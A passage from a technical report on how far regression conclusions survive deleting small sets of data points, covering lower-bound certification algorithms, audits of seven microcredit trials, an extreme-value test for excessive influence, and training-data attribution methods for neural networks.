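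In their experiments, Moitra and Rohatgi therefore used a simpler version with far fewer regions, based on 30 to 100 random points. Some residuals change sign within these regions. The linear program counts removing those points as zero and removing each of the others as the smallest amount possible, so it can only underestimate the amount removed. A second bound relies on the fact that a refit cannot have a larger squared error on the kept points than the original coefficients. If every line in a region has large errors on many points, many points must be removed. The algorithm takes the larger of the two bounds in each region, and the smallest of these over all regions is a valid lower bound for any dataset.

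In the five-point example, the observed outcomes divide the possible heights of the flat line into intervals. Between 4 and 6, the residual at *x* = 10 is at most 11. The solution that removes the least weight takes 8.33 units of weight times residual from this point, and dividing by 11 gives 0.76. Every other interval gives at least 1, so the fractional stability is between 0.76 and 0.90. Narrower intervals would raise the lower bound towards the true value of 0.83.

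### Results on the Boston data

For the Boston regression on zn, with the number of rooms (rm) and highway access (rad) as controls, NetApprox and the greedy search found sets of 38 to 40 of the 506 tracts. The lower bound was 22.4, so an analyst would have to delete at least 23 whole tracts to change the result. The stability is therefore between about 4.5 and 8 per cent of the data, and no set of 1 per cent would be enough.

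For 116 of the 156 ordered pairs of explanatory variables, the upper bound was at most twice the lower bound. Deleting fewer than ten tracts could change some conclusions, while others would provably hold even if more than half the data were deleted.

Computation time limits the method to about three coefficients. One simulated dataset with 500 points and three coefficients took three hours on a laptop, most of it for the lower bound. The integer-programming solver from the previous section gives tighter bounds on most of the Boston pairs but also performs poorly beyond a few coefficients. The exact algorithm of Konrad and Kuschnig leaves no gap between the upper and lower bounds, but only for the ratio problems it covers.

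### A spectral lower bound

Freund and Hopkins found a lower bound that takes less than a second to compute, even with many coefficients. It uses two constants, each of which must hold for every linear combination *v* of the explanatory variables:

- The mean of *v*² × residual² is at most C₁ times the mean of *v*².
- The mean of *v*⁴ is at most C₂ times the square of the mean of *v*².

C₂ is large when a few points supply most of the variation in some combination. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, deleting a share α of the points removes at most a share √(C₂α) of the sum of squares of any combination. The target can then change by at most

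s√(C₁α) / (1 − √(C₂α)),

where *s* is 1 divided by the root mean square of what remains of the target's variable after a regression on the other variables. To flip the sign of a coefficient *b*, the change must reach |*b*|, which requires

α ≥ b² / (s√C₁ + |b|√C₂)².

The algorithm gets valid values of C₁ and C₂ from the largest singular values of two matrices, hence the name spectral.

For the simulated regression with four variables, this method proved that flipping the sign requires removing at least 102 of the 1,000 points. No earlier method had given a useful lower bound for this regression. Part of the gap between 102 and 409 comes from the formula. However large the coefficient is, the bound stays below a fraction 1/C₂ of the data, and C₂ is at least about 3 for normally distributed variables. The method can therefore never prove that a result would survive removing much more than a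 third of such data.

Rare dummy variables are a bigger problem. If a dummy equals 1 for 1 per cent of the points, the means of its square and its fourth power are both 0.01. C₂ is then at least 0.01/0.01² = 100, and the method cannot certify that a result would survive the removal of more than 1 per cent of the data. The method gave no useful bound for Martinez's regression or for the incarceration study in the previous section. For the microcredit trials, it never proved that more than three deletions were necessary, even where the exact number was 15.

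### Certificates for regressions with many coefficients

For economic regressions with tens or hundreds of coefficients, the first useful lower bounds came from Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*. Their basic algorithm, ACRE, splits the removal effect of a set into the sum of its influence scores and a correction. Sorting the scores gives the largest possible sum for every *k*. The correction is at most

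√P × √Q / (1 − √L).

In the notation of the deletion formulas, *P*, *Q* and *L* are sums over all pairs of removed points, including each point paired with itself. *P* sums h_ij a_i a_j, *Q* sums h_ij r_i r_j, and *L* sums h_ij². When *L* is close to 1, the remaining data might barely determine some coefficient, and the bound allows for this. If *L* reaches 1, there is no bound.

Finding the *k* points that maximise any of these sums is hard, so ACRE computes upper bounds on them instead. For each point, it adds up the *k* largest entries in that point's row of the table of pairs, then it adds up the *k* largest row totals. No set of *k* points can have a larger sum, because each point in the set contributes only *k* entries. The smallest *k* for which this bound exceeds the coefficient is a lower bound on the stability.

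If we delete one of the five points, this bound gives a maximum change of about 4.5, but the largest actual change is 3.6. The bound overestimates because it combines values from different points. The largest *P* and *L* come from the point at *x* = 10, while the largest *Q* comes from the point at *x* = 4, which has the largest residual.

The bound is valid for any dataset, but Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that it is tight under the assumptions that the points are independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails and that the outcome follows a linear model with normal noise. Under these assumptions, the upper and lower bounds on the removal effect nearly coincide when *k* is well below both n/√d and n²/d². In simulations with 4,000 points and 50 coefficients, ACRE was almost tight until enough points were deleted to move the estimate outside its 95 per cent confidence interval. The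 spectral bound of Freund and Hopkins was useless over the same range.

Other theorems rely on similar assumptions but give no guarantee for a particular dataset. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* proves that, when the data are independent, light-tailed and well-conditioned, least squares is very probably robust to deleting any small share of the points. An analyst cannot confirm that real data meet these conditions, but ACRE's certificate is valid even if they don't.

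### Allowing for rare categories

On Martinez's data, ACRE could certify only that the result would survive the deletion of any seven observations. The regression has a dummy variable for each country, and Montenegro has only eight observations. Deleting all eight leaves the coefficient on Montenegro's dummy undetermined, so ACRE's bound fails, even though the coefficient of interest may hardly change.

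An example from Rubinstein and Hopkins shows how hard this problem is. A dummy variable equals 1 for about 1 per cent of the points, and the sign of the main coefficient survives the deletion of at least 15 per cent of the data. Tiny changes to the dummy's values for the other 99 per cent of points make the result extremely fragile, but neither one-pass ranking nor greedy search detects this fragility. A method whose output varies smoothly with the data gives nearly the same answer before and after the changes, so it cannot certify that the original result is robust.

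Their second algorithm, OHARE, treats the categories separately. It first subtracts each country's mean from that country's rows, which leaves the coefficients on the other variables unchanged. Deleting a row then has a direct effect and also shifts the mean of the country's remaining rows. OHARE bounds both effects for every possible number of deletions from each country, then uses dynamic programming to find the worst way to divide *k* deletions among the countries. This raised the lower bound for Martinez's regression from 8 to 29. OHARE handles only one set of categories this way, so nearly empty categories in several sets at once are still a problem.

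The table gives the results for all 14 regressions that Rubinstein and Hopkins audited. The first has more than 200 coefficients and the others have 18 each. The lower bounds come from OHARE and the upper bounds from the greedy search.

| Regression | Points | Lower bound | Upper bound | Share of the data | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night lights and GDP | 3,895 | 29 | 110 | 0.74–2.82% | 3.8 |
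| Cash transfers, ineligible households | 4,543 | 5 | 5 | 0.11% | 1.0 |
| Cash transfers, ineligible households | 3,769 | 17 | 21 | 0.45–0.56% | 1.2 |
| Cash transfers, ineligible households | 4,191 | 20 | 26 | 0.48–0.62% | 1.3 |
| Cash transfers, eligible households | 10,781 | 119 | 224 | 1.10–2.08% | 1.9 |
| Cash transfers, eligible households | 9,489 | 126 | 314 | 1.33–3.31% | 2.5 |
| Cash transfers, eligible households | 10,368 | 178 | 555 | 1.72–5.35% | 3.1 |
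| Oregon, good general health | 23,361 | 77 | 257 | 0.33–1.10% | 3.3 |
| Oregon, health better than poor | 23,361 | 40 | 149 | 0.17–0.64% | 3.7 |
| Oregon, health stable or improving | 23,407 | 52 | 184 | 0.22–0.79% | 3.5 |
| Oregon, days in good health overall | 21,881 | 21 | 72 | 0.10–0.33% | 3.4 |
| Oregon, days in good physical health | 21,384 | 25 | 84 | 0.12–0.39% | 3.4 |
| Oregon, days in good mental health | 21,601 | 31 | 118 | 0.14–0.55% | 3.8 |
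| Oregon, no sign of depression | 23,147 | 32 | 116 | 0.14–0.50% | 3.6 |

With a threshold of 1 per cent of the data, the bounds settle 12 of the 14 cases. Nine results are fragile because a set smaller than the threshold is known to flip the sign. The three results for eligible households are stable because no set that small can flip it. The results for night lights and good general health remain undecided.

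The Oregon estimates use the lottery as an instrument for insurance, so each is the ratio of two regression coefficients. The ratio can change sign only if one of the coefficients does. Reversing the lottery's effect on insurance takes at least 669 deletions, so a smaller set can change the sign only by reversing the lottery's effect on health. The table gives the bounds for that regression.

The figures for eligible households apply to a modified regression. At first, the bounds weakened after about 50 deletions. Rubinstein and Hopkins traced this to about 50 households, out of more than 10,000, that accounted for over 80 per cent of the variance in land ownership. After putting land on a logarithmic scale, they could certify many more deletions. They had also dropped records with invalid or missing answers. Because of these changes, the certificates do not cover the published regressions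 exactly.

OHARE took 25 seconds on the night-lights data and up to about nine minutes on the Oregon data. Memory is the tighter limit because the algorithm stores several *n* × *n* tables. The largest run needed more than 50 gigabytes.

### Certificates for other models

Rubinstein and Hopkins name logistic regression and the lasso as next steps. For models trained by gradient descent, *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes a range for every parameter at each step of training. The range contains the parameter's value under any permitted removal, substitution or poisoning of the data. Computing the ranges with simple interval arithmetic is efficient but conservative, because excess width in a range carries over into the next step. Mixed-integer programming gives an exact analysis but takes more computation. The experiments include autonomous driving and medical images.

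*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) introduces the first sound and complete method for certifying models against training-time attacks. Sound means that the method never certifies a result that a permitted change could overturn, and complete means that it can settle every case given enough time. The step-by-step relaxations in Abstract Gradient Training are sound but incomplete, so when they fail to certify a model, a damaging change may or may not exist.

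### Reporting the two bounds

A report should give both bounds, the method behind each and the range left open between them. For Martinez's regression, it could read: "Deleting 110 of 3,895 observations (2.8 per cent) reverses the sign. No set of 28 or fewer (0.7 per cent) does. We do not know whether a set of 29 to 109 would." It should also state which result the bounds apply to, because a certificate for the sign does not cover statistical significance, which fewer deletions may remove.

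When the bounds are far apart, the conclusion depends on how much of the data could plausibly have been different. Martinez's sign is safe if that share is 0.5 per cent and fragile if it is 3 per cent, but at 1 per cent the question is open. The midpoint of the bounds has no special meaning, since the true stability could lie anywhere between them.

An analyst who needs an answer at 1 per cent can try to tighten either bound. Swapping points in and out of the greedy set may reveal a smaller set that still flips the sign, which lowers the upper bound. To raise the lower bound, the analyst can look for what is weakening the certificate, such as a rare category or a variable dominated by a few points. If no method gives a useful lower bound, as with the incarceration study, the analyst should report that the stability is "at most 28" and not claim robustness.

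## Reading the answer: seven microcredit trials and how much influence is normal

At least four teams have searched the same seven microcredit trials for influential households, so readers can compare the methods on real data. The trials took place in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia, Morocco and the Philippines. In each, researchers randomly gave some communities or loan applicants better access to credit. Rachael Meager combined the data in 2019 to study how far the results from one country apply to others.

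### The target and what the searches found

Broderick and colleagues regress household business profit on an intercept and a treatment variable, so the target is the difference in mean profit between the treated and control groups. They leave out control variables, which barely change the estimates or standard errors in these trials. Each removed data point is one household. The audit measures how many households must be removed before the estimate changes sign, and how many before it becomes statistically significant with the opposite sign (a significant reversal).

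None of the seven estimates is significant at the 5 per cent level on the full data. The conclusion that might be overturned by removing observations is therefore "no clear effect on profit".

| Trial | Households | Effect on profit (standard error) | Sign change: one-pass | Sign change: greedy | Reversal at 1% level: one-pass | Reversal at 1% level: greedy | Reversal at 5% level: one-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
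| Bosnia | 1,195 | 37.5 (19.8) | 14 | 13 | 49 | 39 | 40 |
| Ethiopia | 3,113 | 7.3 (7.9) | 1 | 1 | 117 | 13 | 66 |
| India | 6,863 | 16.7 (11.8) | 6 | 6 | 41 | 35 | 32 |
| Mexico | 16,560 | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 | 1 | 20 | 12 | 15 |
| Mongolia | 961 | −0.34 (0.22) | 16 | 15 | 43 | 37 | 38 |
| Morocco | 5,498 | 17.5 (11.4) | 11 | 11 | 35 | 33 | 30 |
| Philippines | 1,113 | 66.6 (78.1) | 9 | 9 | 74 | 54 | 58 |

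The estimates and the last column come from Broderick and colleagues, and the other counts from Kuschnig and colleagues. The one-pass counts are predictions made by adding up scores without refitting the model.

The two methods' counts never differ by more than one household for a sign change, but they differ in every trial for a significant reversal, and in Ethiopia the one-pass count is nine times the greedy one. The standard errors explain most of that gap. Deleting one Ethiopian household takes the estimate from 7.3 to −0.05 and cuts its standard error from 7.9 to 2.5, so this household accounts for about 90 per cent of the estimated variance. Significance is much easier to reach without it, but one-pass ranking calculates all its scores with the household still in the data and therefore predicts that many more deletions are needed.

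The refit confirms this. When Broderick and colleagues deleted the 66 households selected from the ranking to reach significance at the 5 per cent level, the estimate fell to −8.8 with a standard error of 1.9. The *t*-statistic was −4.7, well beyond the −1.96 required.

Kuschnig and colleagues present the Ethiopian result as a case of masking, but also report that removing households in the original ranked order and refitting gives counts close to the greedy ones in these trials. Most of the difference therefore comes from relying on the prediction instead of refitting, and little from choosing the wrong households.

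### Why the published counts differ

The reported number of households whose deletion significantly reverses the Mexico result is 12, 15 or 20, depending on the method and significance level. One-pass ranking predicts 20 for the 1 per cent level and 15 for the 5 per cent level, while the greedy result for the 1 per cent level is 12. Deleting the 15 households gives an estimate of 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55. The *t*-statistic is therefore 2.76, which passes the 1 per cent threshold of 2.58, so even with one-pass ranking, 20 households were more than necessary.

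Exact methods can find the minimum number of deletions needed to change the sign. Konrad and Kuschnig confirm that 15 or fewer are enough in every trial. Freund and Hopkins's exact difference-in-means method found a trial that needs all 15. This must be Mongolia, because the greedy search needed at most 13 in every other trial. The counts of 1 for Ethiopia and Mexico are also minimal. No exact method covers significant reversals, so all the reversal counts in the table are upper bounds.

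### The exact traces

In 2026 Konrad and Kuschnig ran their exact ratio method on the seven trials for every number of removals *k*. They plotted the largest possible change against *k*, once for raising the estimate and once for lowering it, and compared these traces with the greedy search's results. The traces are exact only for fixed inputs, which matters little when fifteen households are removed but more when several hundred are.

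The greedy search fails most clearly in Mongolia, when the aim is to lower the estimate. The best set changes sharply at one value of *k* and stays different, while the greedy search keeps adding to a worse set and the gap widens. When the aim is to raise the estimate, the best sets are often non-nested, but only briefly, and the greedy search achieves nearly the same change with a partly different set of households.

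This failure does not affect the count of 15. The Mongolian estimate is negative, so flipping its sign means raising it, and the greedy search works well in that direction. But an analyst who wanted to know how harmful the loans could be made to look, which means lowering the estimate, would get the wrong answer.

In the other six trials, non-nested sets are also common, but the greedy search usually comes close to the largest change. The Philippine traces are the most lopsided. The trace for raising the estimate is flat at first and then accelerates, and the trace for lowering it does the opposite.

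Konrad and Kuschnig recommend reporting both traces over a range of *k*. A large jump at the start means a few records matter a great deal, while a gradual rise means influence is spread over many points. A sudden change in the set's membership is a warning that a greedy search may have gone wrong.

### How many removals ordinary data would need

To judge whether 15 households out of 961 is very few, we need to know how many it would take in data with nothing unusual in them.

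The standard error is σ/√*n*, where the noise σ is the standard deviation of the influence scores after multiplying each one by *n*. Deleting the most influential share α of the points shifts the estimate by about σ times a factor that depends on the shape of the data. If the scores are normally distributed, this factor is φ(z_α), where z_α is the value that a share α of a standard normal distribution exceeds and φ(z_α) is the height of the bell curve at that value.

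An estimate with *t*-statistic *t* is *t* standard errors, or tσ/√*n*, from zero, so its sign flips once φ(z_α) reaches t/√*n*. With 10,000 points and a *t*-statistic of 2, t/√*n* is 0.02. The bell curve has this height at 2.45, and 0.72 per cent of the distribution lies above that value. Deleting about 72 points is therefore enough to flip the sign, even if every record is correct and the model is true.

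| Points | *t* = 2 | *t* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27 (2.7%) | 87 (8.7%) |
| 10,000 | 72 (0.72%) | 208 (2.1%) |
| 100,000 | 199 (0.20%) | 553 (0.55%) |

A result that is just significant in a sample of 10,000 will therefore usually fail a 1 per cent rule. The normal assumption suits a trial that compares two groups of similar size with normally distributed outcomes. In a regression where the explanatory variable and the noise are both normal, each score is a product of two normal variables, so large scores are more common and about 43 points are enough instead of 72.

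Broderick and colleagues express the same condition in terms of signal, noise and shape. The signal is the change needed to overturn the conclusion, the noise is σ, and the shape depends on the distribution of the scores, equalling φ(z_α) when they are normal. A conclusion fails when the signal divided by the noise is no greater than the shape. For a removal of 1 per cent, the shape is 0.0266 for normal scores and at most 0.0995 for any distribution. They argue that the signal-to-noise ratio matters most, because the shape varies relatively little between common distributions.

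A larger sample of the same kind changes neither the signal nor the noise, so Broderick and colleagues conclude that a researcher who needs a robust answer has to ask a different question or use different data.

The upper limit on the shape, √(α(1 − α)), also gives a minimum number of deletions needed to flip a sign. Setting the limit equal to *t*/√*n* shows that, to first order, this minimum is about *t*², whatever the sample size. Flipping the sign therefore takes at least about 4 deletions for a *t*-statistic of 2 and 25 for a *t*-statistic of 5.

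Applying the normal formula to the seven trials shows which of them are unusually fragile:

| Trial | *t*-statistic | Deletions needed with normal scores | Deletions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 1.90 | 28 | 13 |
| Ethiopia | 0.92 | 18 | 1 |
| India | 1.41 | 41 | 6 |
| Mexico | 0.77 | 31 | 1 |
| Mongolia | 1.53 | 20 | 15 |
| Morocco | 1.54 | 41 | 11 |
| Philippines | 0.85 | 11 | 9 |

The results for Mongolia and the Philippines are close to what normally distributed scores would produce. The signs of these two estimates are fragile mainly because the estimates are small compared with the noise. In Ethiopia, India and Mexico, a few households have far more influence than they would under a normal distribution. The most influential Mexican household has a score of 4.95, whose square is 71 per cent of the squared standard error.

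When 1 per cent of the data is removed, heavy tails can make a result look less fragile for a given amount of noise, because a few enormous values inflate σ. In simulations by Broderick and colleagues, the shape is only 0.0022 for the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. But when one household in 16,560 is removed, almost all of the influence may come from that household. The shape therefore varies most for the very small sets that attract the most attention.

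Results with strong *t*-statistics can also be reversed by fewer deletions than the benchmark predicts. The Oregon Medicaid estimate reversed after 155 deletions, but it would have taken about 330 if the influence scores were normally distributed.

### A test for excessive influence

Konrad and Kuschnig ask how large an effect the most influential set of a given size would have by chance alone. Their test, which they presented at ICLR in 2026, compares the observed effect with the distribution of maximum effects expected by chance.

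An ordinary significance test would mislead here because the search has already picked the most extreme set. An old rule from *Regression Diagnostics* has the same problem. It flags any point that moves a coefficient by more than 2/√*n* standard errors, a threshold suited to a point picked at random. With normal scores, nearly 5 per cent of ordinary points exceed it, which is close to 500 in a sample of 10,000.

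Extreme value theory describes the largest of many random draws. After rescaling, the largest draw can have only three types of limiting distribution. Konrad and Kuschnig rule out the Weibull type, which is bounded above, because influence has no upper limit. That leaves the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially, and the Fréchet distribution, whose upper tail shrinks only as a power, so very large values stay fairly likely.

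The choice depends on the size of the set and on the tails of the data:

- If *k* stays fixed as the sample grows, and the explanatory variable or the residuals have a power-law tail, the limit is Fréchet. Its shape parameter ξ is the exponent of the heavier tail, meaning that the chance of exceeding a value *v* falls roughly as *v*^−ξ.
- If *k* stays fixed and neither has such a tail, the limit is Gumbel.
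- If *k* grows with the sample, but more slowly than *n*, the limit is Gumbel as long as the product of the explanatory variable and the residual has a finite variance.

The result for growing sets is less secure than the other two because its proof applies a central limit theorem to the sum over the removed points, even though the search selects those points for being extreme.

To run the test, an analyst takes these steps:

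1. Find the most influential set of the chosen size and record its removal effect δ.
2. Estimate the tail exponents of the explanatory variable and the residuals. Use the Gumbel distribution if 1/ξ is close to zero or the set counts as growing, and the Fréchet distribution otherwise.
3. Leave out the set, split the remaining data into *M* blocks, and use the greedy algorithm to find the largest influence in each block. Deleting a point from a small block has a larger effect than deleting it from the full sample, so these values need to be on the full-sample scale.
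4. Fit the location *a* and scale *b* of the distribution to the *M* maxima. For the Gumbel distribution, add *b* log *M* to *a*, because a block offers fewer candidates than the full sample.
5. Calculate the probability of an effect of at least δ. For the Gumbel distribution, this is 1 − exp(−exp(−(δ − a)/b)).

An analyst who tests several coefficients or set sizes also needs to correct for multiple tests, because the extreme value distribution accounts only for the search among sets of one size.

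In the ruggedness regression from the start of this report, removing the Seychelles and Rwanda lowers the African coefficient by 0.070. With *a* = 0.028 and *b* = 0.006, the *p*-value is about 0.001, so the pair's influence is excessive. The table gives results from this and other applications.

| Coefficient | Points removed | Change | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruggedness and income in Africa | The Seychelles | Falls by 0.077 | Excessive, *p* < 0.001 |
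| Ruggedness and income in Africa | The Seychelles and Lesotho | Falls by 0.046 | Not excessive, *p* = 0.22 |
| Head and leg length of sparrows | 1 of 1,295 | 0.011 to 0.219 | Excessive, *p* < 0.001 |
| Law school data, "other" race | 77 of 20,800 | −0.041 to 0.112 | Not excessive |
| Law school data, "other" race | 17 of 20,800 | −0.041 to −0.022 | Excessive, *p* = 0.019 |
| Adult income data, male | 325 of 32,561 | 0.062 to 0.099 or 0.021 | Not excessive in either direction |
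| Crime and house values in Boston | 6 of 506 | −0.108 to −0.035 | Excessive, *p* = 0.001 |

The law school results show that a set of people can change the conclusion without having unusually large influence. Deleting 77 people reverses the sign and makes the new estimate significant, yet by the test their influence is within normal variation. Only 378 people in the data belong to the category in question, so the 77 are a fifth of that category. Deleting 17 people leaves the sign unchanged, but their influence is more than chance would explain.

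The result also depends on which set the analyst tests. The Seychelles and Lesotho together have less influence than the Seychelles alone, so they are not the most influential pair, and their *p*-value is little evidence about the Seychelles. In a regression of crime rates on racial composition, two pairs of communities shift the coefficient in opposite directions. Each pair's influence is excessive when the pairs are tested in turn, but testing all four communities together gives a *p*-value of 0.49.

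Konrad and Kuschnig describe the test as deliberately conservative, but two errors make it less so by lowering the *p*-value. Their simulations show that the fitted scale *b* tends to be slightly too small, and the maxima are too small when a greedy search misses the best set in a block. The theory also assumes that the explanatory variable and the residuals are independent, which fails when the noise is larger for some values of the variable than for others. In most designs, however, simulated maxima approached the predicted distributions with samples of only 50 to 100 points.

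The paper does not apply the test to the microcredit trials, and Konrad and Kuschnig's conference slides use them only to illustrate why the *p*-value of a selected household needs correcting. Business profits have heavy tails, so the Fréchet distribution would probably apply. If the tail exponent is 2 or less, the variance is infinite and influence can be arbitrarily large, so the test might not flag even the Mexican household.

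### What a small decisive set can mean

A data error is the simplest explanation, and it is most convincing when one or two records decide the result and a specific mistake would explain their values. In the sparrow data, one bird's head and leg measurements, which are in adjacent columns, would both be close to average if they were swapped, and a second bird has the same value in both columns. In the Mexico trial, if the two groups are about the same size, the decisive household's profit over two weeks was about 41,000 dollars (adjusted for purchasing power) away from its group's mean. That could be a misplaced decimal point, a monthly figure in the wrong column, or a large business. Finding out which requires checking the original questionnaire, because the size of the number isn't enough to tell.

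The decisive households may instead be the ones the treatment works for. Kuschnig and colleagues point out that if 1 per cent of people respond to a programme, deleting ten people from a sample of 1,000 can erase a real effect. The same can happen in research on rare diseases or economic crises, where a few cases provide most of the information. Microcredit fits this explanation fairly well. Meager found that the effect on profit is probably zero for most households and positive mainly among those with the highest profits, and earlier work found stronger responses among households that already had business experience.

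To support this reading, the analyst needs characteristics recorded before the trial, such as whether the household already ran a business, and the same pattern in other trials. The outcomes of the decisive households are not evidence for it, because in a comparison of means the search always selects the highest outcomes in one group and the lowest in the other. The selected households will therefore look unusual even if everyone responds the same way.

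If the signal is weak, there may be nothing wrong or special about the points. Under the benchmark above, this is the default explanation when the number of deletions is close to what normal scores would require, the trace rises gradually, and the selected records have nothing else in common. Mongolia and the Philippines meet the first condition. Kuschnig and colleagues suggest combining several underpowered studies in such cases, but pooling does not guarantee a stable answer. Broderick and colleagues fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model, designed for heavy-tailed profits, to all seven trials together. Deleting 31 of about 35,000 households still changed the sign of the average effect on the size of losses.

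Broderick and colleagues stress a fourth reading, that the result may be valid for the sample but a poor guide to other populations. One objection is that real populations do not differ from the sample in the most damaging way possible. This objection is strong when the decisive points are scattered at random, but weaker when they share a trait that policy affects. For example, a lender that turned away existing business owners would exclude the households on which the estimate depends. Results from other places and years are the best evidence on whether the finding applies elsewhere.

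More than one reading can be true. The Mexican household's record could accurately describe a real business, and the trial could still provide little evidence about borrowers elsewhere.

### Why deleting the points is not the remedy

The estimate without the decisive set is biased, because the search chose those points for the effect their removal has on the estimate. Its standard error also doesn't account for the search, so the new figure shouldn't be reported as a corrected estimate.

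In the Philippine trial, the original estimate was 67 with a standard error of 78. Deleting four households changes it to 139 with a standard error of 67, which is significant and positive, while deleting 58 changes it to −122 with a standard error of 49, which is significant and negative. There is no more reason to believe either of these figures than the original estimate. Deletion can produce a significant result even from pure noise. In a sample of 10,000 with normal scores and an estimate of exactly zero, deleting the most influential 1 per cent moves the estimate by about 2.7 standard errors.

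Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep the full-sample result and report its sensitivity alongside the standard error. When the test finds excessive influence, Konrad and Kuschnig recommend documenting the influential set, investigating why it differs and usually analysing it separately. They accept excluding measurement errors and outliers that are irrelevant to the question. They advise against trimming or capping extreme values because this creates artificial data.

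If the investigation finds an error, the analyst should correct the record from its source where possible and apply the same check to every record. Checking only the influential records would remove the mistakes that favour one conclusion and leave the other mistakes in place. For Mexico, the main result would remain −4.5 with a standard error of 5.9. The report would add that deleting one household reverses the sign and that deleting 12 makes the reversal significant at the 1 per cent level. It would also describe what that one household's questionnaire shows.

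## Neural networks and data attribution

Data attribution is the study of how a trained model's behaviour depends on its training data. A developer might ask which documents led a language model to repeat a false claim, or how a classifier would label an image if it had been trained without one supplier's data. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes the aim as predicting a model's output for any choice of training data without retraining it. Finding the most influential subset is the worst-case version of this task.

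### What changes when the model is a neural network

Neural networks have no exact deletion formula like the one for least squares. To find the true effect of removing a set, we have to retrain the network without it. Retraining takes minutes for a small image classifier but is rarely practical for a large language model.

Neural networks also have no unique best fit. Many different parameter values fit the data about equally well, and the ones that training reaches depend on random starting values and the random order of the examples. If we train a network twice on the same data, its predictions will differ somewhat. Comparing one run on the full data with one run without *S* therefore mixes the effect of the removal with this noise. The usual solution is to define the removal effect as a difference between averages:

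removal effect of *S* = average target over runs on the full data − average target over runs without *S*.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained networks on random subsets of the data, several times on each subset. They measured the noise as the ratio of the variance between runs on the same subset to the variance of the average output between subsets. The typical ratio was 3.43 for ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, so the random seed affected the output for a typical image more than the choice of subset did. The ratio was 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task.

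Averaging over *R* runs divides the noise variance by *R*, but the remaining noise can still bias a search. If the search retrains the model without each of many candidate sets and picks the set with the largest measured effect, part of that effect is probably due to chance. The final estimate should come from new runs with different seeds.

Some questions call for a different definition of the removal effect. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting values and the order of the examples, so that the same data always produce the same model. In this setting, which they call single-model attribution, the removal effect is the change in that one model. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) instead predict how a removal changes the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. Removing some examples can change this distribution drastically while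 leaving its average the same.

The choice of definition can change which examples count as influential. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) scored the same blocks of training text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. The rank correlations between runs ranged from −0.01 to 0.09, so a block's rank in one run was almost no help in predicting its rank in another.

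### How the scores are computed

Most attribution methods score each training example and add up the scores to predict the effect of removing a group. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, states this additivity as a working assumption of its methods. Ranking examples by these scores and removing the top *k* is the one-pass ranking described in earlier sections and has the same weaknesses. The methods differ in how they compute the scores.

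Influence functions require the inverse of the Hessian. For a network with 10 million parameters, this matrix has 10^14 entries, too many to store or invert directly. EK-FAC, an approximation from 2018, treats each layer separately and builds the inverse from much smaller matrices. It is efficient enough for large language models.

TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, shrinks the gradients instead. It multiplies each example's gradient by a random matrix, which reduces millions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving how similar the gradients are. These shorter lists serve as the explanatory variables in a regression, so the matrix to invert has only a few thousand rows. TRAK usually averages the scores over several trained models. The projection loses some information, and *DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason why such methods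 are often less accurate.

Other methods differentiate through the training process. TracIn (2020) and SOURCE (2024) do this approximately, and Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC does it exactly. MAGIC gives each example a weight in the training loss, so each parameter update depends on the previous parameters and the weights of the examples in that batch. It then works backwards from the target through the updates, adding up each weight's contribution at every step. This gives the exact influence score of every training example for that one target. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that ordinary influence functions are a limiting case of this kind of differentiation, even when the loss has no unique minimum.

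MAGIC computes the exact derivative, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing the example, as it did for the point at *x* = 10 in the five-point regression. MAGIC also requires a smooth training process, in which small changes to the weights change the derivative only slightly. Many standard training routines are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting the attribution after a few hundred training steps is enough to fix this, but the scores then leave out the influence of the earliest data.

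Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2022, estimate influence without using derivatives. The method requires training a great many models on random subsets of the data and recording the target each time. A linear regression then predicts the target from a list of ones and zeros showing which examples were included, and its coefficients are the scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) replaces the linear regression with a model that allows examples to interact. Its experiments include a case with only 12 groups of training data, where three groups can be chosen in 220 ways. In such a case, an analyst may be able to retrain once with each candidate set removed and skip the approximation.

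Leverage is a particular concern for neural networks, which often have more parameters than training examples. In least squares, the average leverage approaches 1 as the number of coefficients approaches the number of points. Rubinstein and Hopkins designed rescaled influence functions, described earlier, for models with this many parameters. The rescaling takes little extra computation but does not capture interactions between examples.

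### The linear datamodeling score

The most common test of these methods is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced together with TRAK:

1. Draw *M* random sets of training examples, all of the same size.
2. For each set, add up its members' scores to predict the effect of removing it.
3. Retrain without each set, ideally several times with different seeds, and record the average effect.
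4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual effects, which compares only their rankings.

If d_j is the difference between the two ranks of set *j* and there are no ties, the score is

LDS = 1 − 6 × (sum of d_j²) / (M(M² − 1)).

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. Researchers usually average the score over many test examples.

The two clusters from earlier sections show how a method can do well on this test and still miss the worst set. Suppose a dataset of 200 points contains both clusters. The first has ten identical points, each with leverage 0.09 and influence score 1, and the second has ten points, each with leverage 0.001 and score 2. The other 180 points have almost no influence. We draw five random sets of ten points and count how many come from each cluster.

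| From the first cluster | From the second cluster | Sum of scores (rank) | Actual effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 (1) | 1.10 (1) |
| 0 | 1 | 2 (2) | 2.00 (2) |
| 3 | 0 | 3 (3) | 4.11 (4) |
| 0 | 2 | 4 (4) | 4.01 (3) |
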